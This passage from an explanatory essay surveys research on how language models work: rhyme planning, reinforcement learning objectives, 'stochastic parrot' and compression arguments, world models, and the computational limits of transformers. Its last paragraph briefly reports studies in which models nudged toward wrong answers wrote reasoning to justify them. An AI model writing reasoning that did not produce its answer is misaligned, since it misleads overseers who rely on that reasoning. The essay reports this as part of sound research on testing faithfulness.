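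- When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words leading up to the rhyme changed along with it.
- When they suppressed the features for both words and added one for "green" from another poem, the final word changed, but only if they intervened at the line break.
- In a random sample of 25 poems, adding features for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70% of the time.

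This is good evidence that a representation of a later word affected the words before it. Such features appeared in only about half of the poems examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder missed some features.

Four studies from 2026 looked for the same mechanism in open models. Maar, Paperno and colleagues added steering vectors for a rhyme such as "-ight" (*What's the plan?*). Hanna and Ameisen changed the activity of transcoder features for rhyming sounds (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*). Ma and Rui patched in hidden states from a poem with a different rhyme (*Where's the Plan?*), and Jacopin used both transcoder features and patching (*Planning or Improvisation?*).

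| Study | Parameters of the models | Place of the intervention | Lines with the new rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 1–32 billion | Last word of the first line | About as many as normally rhyme, except in the weakest models |
| Maar and colleagues | 1–32 billion | Line break | Many only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B |
| Ma and Rui | Up to 70 billion | Line break | Up to 63% in Gemma 3 27B, almost none in the others |
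| Hanna and Ameisen | 0.6–14 billion | End of the first line | About 40% in the larger models |
| Jacopin (patching) | 0.6–2.6 billion | Line break | 11 of 1,260, compared with 4 without patching |

Changing the hidden state of the first line's last word is weak evidence of planning by itself, because it changes the word that the second line has to rhyme with, and even a model that ignored the rhyme until the last moment would respond in the same way. The words before the rhyme are more informative. When Maar and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B towards "-ight", for instance, "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They then deleted the first line and the rhyming word and had the model complete the second line. The model produced the new rhyme after steered lines about as often as it produced the original rhyme after normal lines. They conclude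 that planning is universal in language models with at least a billion parameters.

Hanna and Ameisen ran a stricter test. They kept steering the model towards the new rhyme and compared how often it produced that rhyme after the new lead-up and after the original one. In Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, the new lead-up hardly helped. The larger models seemed to detect that the line was about to end and then attend back to the first line for the rhyme. The claim of universal planning therefore seems too strong. A steering vector for "-ight" may also carry topics that "-ight" words share, such as night and light, and these could change the middle of a line without any planning.

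The location of the plan also varies between models. Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from the line break in the largest Qwen and Llama models too, but patching there had almost no effect on the rhyme. Jacopin found that steering at the line break made the added word the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples and did not change the rhyme. He thinks this limits where the Claude result holds but does not refute it. His method selects features that promote a word directly, so it could miss a plan stored in another form. A model could also plan by repeatedly reading the rhyme from the first line, without storing anything at the line break.

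The evidence is clearer for planning one word ahead. Qwen3 14B usually chose "an" when a word like "accountant" was to follow, and removing the features for the upcoming noun made "an" less likely. The two smallest models always chose "a". Some models that could work out that one dog was left still wrote "there are 1 dog".

### How reinforcement learning changes the objective

Developers usually continue training with reinforcement learning. The model writes a complete response, a person or program scores it, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more likely. The objective is now the average score of whole responses, often minus a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model.

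Suppose 70% of texts answer a question with a popular mistake and 30% answer it correctly. The best pretrained predictor gives the two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If only the correct answer earns a reward and there is no penalty, the best policy gives it a probability of 1. The output is still a distribution over next tokens, but it no longer estimates what people would write.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning also puts more pressure on a model to plan. In pretraining, the text supplies the correct earlier words, so a model that wrongly favours "a" before "accountant" still predicts the noun after "an". In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own mistake. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models scored higher on their planning measures than the pretrained versions, which fits this suggestion. But instruction tuning also includes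 other kinds of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

### "Stochastic parrot" and "pattern matching"

Bender, Gebru and colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper mostly about the environmental impact of large models and the biases in their training text. They argued that a language model combines sequences of words according to probabilities, without reference to meaning. In their view, meaning connects words to what a speaker intends to communicate, and training text contains only the words. They also argued that readers find the output meaningful because they habitually assume a text has a speaker.

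This argument doesn't depend on how good the output is, so fluent or correct answers don't refute it. However, many people take the phrase to mean that models only repeat or recombine stored passages. That claim is testable, and it is false in general. An induction head can continue a random sequence that never occurred in training, and the network that learned modular addition correctly added pairs that were not in its training data.

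Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, define understanding as grasping connections, and distinguish three tiers:

- Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet does.
- State-of-the-world understanding connects features into facts, and may update them as a situation changes.
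- Principled understanding replaces a list of separate cases with a rule that covers them all, as in modular addition.

They accept that models also memorise passages and use shallow rules. They ask which mechanisms a model uses for a given task, and think a single model may understand one task but not another.

One objection is that a feature may correlate with the bridge without being about it. Beckmann and Queloz reply that strengthening the feature changes what the model writes, and that training selects internal states for their effects, which gives them a function they can fail to perform. But the experiment strengthened the feature so much that the result is only weak support, and the evidence for the third tier comes mostly from a small network trained on one task.

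Someone who agrees with Bender and colleagues could accept that all of these mechanisms exist and still deny that the model understands, because connections between internal representations don't give it an intention to communicate. The dispute is then about what "understanding" requires, which more experiments on circuits won't settle.

Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, argues that "pattern matching" describes the training objective but explains little about the system that training produces. He compares it to calling a river "just gravity acting on water", which is true but doesn't explain the river's course. He also criticizes the alternatives, arguing that a catalogue of circuits doesn't explain the model as a whole, and that cognitive descriptions lack a mechanism and can't easily explain why performance can drop when only the wording of a task changes.

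Kelly's own proposal is "representational compression", a description at the middle of Marr's three levels. On this account, training preserves patterns that recur across many texts but loses the links between particular claims and the evidence for them. A model can therefore write a correctly formatted reference to a source that doesn't exist. This is a useful way to think about invented references, but it applies less well to documents in the prompt, which the model can still access through attention. It also doesn't yet specify an algorithm, and it doesn't predict whether a model will learn a rule for a task or memorise the cases.

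### "A Markov chain"

In a Markov chain, the probability of the next state depends only on the current state. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) points out that a language model with a limited context window fits this definition if the state is all the text in the window.

If the toy model with the tokens "the", "cat" and "sat" has a window of two tokens, the chain has 3 + 9 = 12 states. From "the cat", it moves to "cat sat" with a probability of 0.905, to "cat the" with 0.063 and to "cat cat" with 0.032. With T tokens and a window of K, the number of states is

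T + T² + … + Tᴷ

and nearly all of it comes from the last term. For 50,000 tokens and a window of 4,000, the logarithm to base 10 is 4,000 × 4.699 = 18,796, so there are about 10^18,796 states. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms.

Older Markov chain programs chose each word by looking at the previous one or two, so they had few enough states to store their probabilities in a table. The table for a language model would be too large to store, and the only practical way to find an entry is to run the model. The Markov chain description is equally true of a model with random weights. Zekri and colleagues use it to prove results about generalisation and the long-run behaviour of generated text, but it can't explain why "the cat" leads to "sat".

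### N-gram statistics and compression

An n-gram model predicts a token from how often it followed the preceding n − 1 tokens in the training text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 3 × 10²³ sequences of five tokens, but a training text of 15 trillion tokens contains at most 15 trillion of them. For most of the sequences missing from the text, the model would have to fall back on counts of shorter sequences.

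Even so, simple statistics reproduce many predictions. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) compared transformers' predictions with those of rules based on N-gram counts. The model's top prediction matched the rules' for 79% of tokens in simple children's stories and 68% in Wikipedia. This comparison favours the rules, because Nguyen chose the best-fitting rule for each prediction after seeing the model's output. The rules describe the output well, but they do not show how the model selects a rule or what it does in the remaining cases.

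*Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, concludes that the circuits researchers have found rule out a pure n-gram account. For example, circuits for one grammatical task also appear in tasks with a similar structure. But the survey stresses that these circuits depend on how frequent words and constructions are, and that they don't show a human-like command of symbolic rules.

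"Compression" is an exact description in one sense. A standard coding method can store a token in about −log₂ p bits if the model gave it probability p, so "sat", at 0.905, takes 0.14 bits. The total over a text is the training loss in different units, so lowering the loss is the same as making the compressed file smaller. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used the language model Chinchilla 70B to compress pieces of images to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for the PNG format. These figures leave out the size of the model, which is far larger than the files.

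People also describe the weights as a compressed copy of the training text. Llama 3.1 8B's weights take up about 128 billion bits at 16 bits each, and it was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which leaves less than a hundredth of a bit per token. The weights can't hold a full copy, although models do memorise some passages word for word. A list of common phrases and a law of physics can both compress data, so the description doesn't specify which of these a model has learned.

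### World model or collection of heuristics?

The small Othello model, whose hidden states revealed which discs were "mine" and "yours", is the standard example of a world model. Beckmann and Queloz report that when researchers kept a quarter of the possible games out of training, the model still made legal moves in those games. When researchers changed a disc in its internal board, its moves were legal on the altered board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later found similar internal boards in larger and newer models. People who cite these results generally define a world model as an internal representation of a situation that the model updates and uses.

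A sceptic might answer that one can also find jet streams in the numbers of a climate simulation, although nobody would say the simulation understands them. Beckmann and Queloz reply that the board is easy to read with linear probes and that the model uses it. They also found that the probe directions for neighbouring squares form a rough grid. The grid is weaker evidence, because earlier researchers had found a faint version of it even with random projections of the moves, and nobody has shown that the model uses the grid.

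*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 forum post, concluded that the model calculates the board state by applying many separate rules, each for a small part of the board, instead of one general procedure. One such rule might be that if a player who holds C4 plays A4 while the opponent holds B4, then B4 changes hands.

These findings are compatible because one concerns what the model represents and the other concerns how the model calculates it. Such rules can even be enough to play Othello perfectly. A capture depends on the new disc, an older disc of the same colour and the line between them. An 8 × 8 board has only 1,036 such combinations, counting each direction separately. A complete set of exact rules would be the general procedure written out case by case, but the model's rules do not seem to be complete and exact. Nanda and colleagues found that the model relied less on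 its internal board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules were good enough by then.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition, under which a model's outputs must be consistent with a single underlying world. For example, the model should treat the same turns as possible after any two routes to the same street corner, and should distinguish between routes to different corners whenever different turns are possible.

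In one study, transformers trained on directions for taxi rides in New York proposed turns that were nearly all legal, and probes could usually read the taxi's position from the hidden states. But the models often treated two routes to the same corner differently, and the map implied by their routes contained streets that don't exist. Closing 1% of the streets lowered accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%.

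The two definitions can also rank models differently. Beckmann and Queloz describe two Othello models, one trained on random legal games and one on expert games. Changing distant squares affected the expert-trained model's moves more, which they take as a sign of more integrated understanding. But in the tests by Vafa and colleagues, only the model trained on random games was consistent. This is plausible because random games and random walks through a city cover unusual situations that experts and taxi drivers avoid.

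Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, proposed a third definition, under which a model that has learned how a world works should use that knowledge when it learns a new task in that world. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it further on a small amount of data to predict the forces on the planets. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r² for masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r. The formulas that best fitted the model's answers looked nothing like this, and they changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

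The result shows that the model had not learned Newtonian mechanics, but it may still have had a model of orbits. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them with forces, and predicting positions doesn't require forces. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello. When they trained models on new tasks, the models tended to treat different boards as alike if the same moves were legal on both, which is all the information needed to predict the next legal move.

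The first definition is therefore enough for testing whether models only track surface statistics, and the Othello results show that they can do more. But a model has to meet the second or third definition before someone can rely on its directions when a street is closed.

### What one forward pass can compute

Another argument against deep reasoning in language models is that a system that takes constant time per token can't reason in a principled way on its own (Kambhampati and colleagues, 2024, cited by Maar and colleagues). Strictly speaking, a longer prompt requires more arithmetic, but the number of layers that must run one after another stays the same.

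Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved an exact version of this limit. If the number of digits in a transformer's calculations grows no faster than the logarithm of the prompt's length, one forward pass can solve only problems in a class called TC0. Circuits can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is, and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. Each gate checks whether at least a certain number of its inputs are 1. TC0 still includes multiplication and sorting.

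Mathematicians believe, but have not proved, that TC0 excludes the problem of finding the order of five cups after an arbitrarily long list of swaps. Applying the swaps one at a time takes one step per swap. A faster method combines neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, so that 1,024 swaps take only 10 rounds. The number of rounds still grows with the list, so any fixed number of layers is eventually too few. But a 32-layer model might have enough layers for very long lists if training found this method. The theorem doesn't identify the length at which a particular model fails.

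A model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers is not bound by the depth limit of a single pass, because it runs again after every token and can read what it wrote. Starting from ABCDE, it could swap the first two cups and write BACDE, then swap the second and third and write BCADE. Each line requires only the previous line and one swap. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that, under certain assumptions about the architecture, if the number of written steps can grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

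These theorems concern what a model with suitable weights could do, but a trained model may write steps that played no part in its answer. Maar and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that had been nudged towards a wrong answer often wrote reasoning to justify it. Researchers can test whether a model uses a written step by changing that step. If the model works from the text, replacing BACDE with CABDE should change the next line to CBADE.
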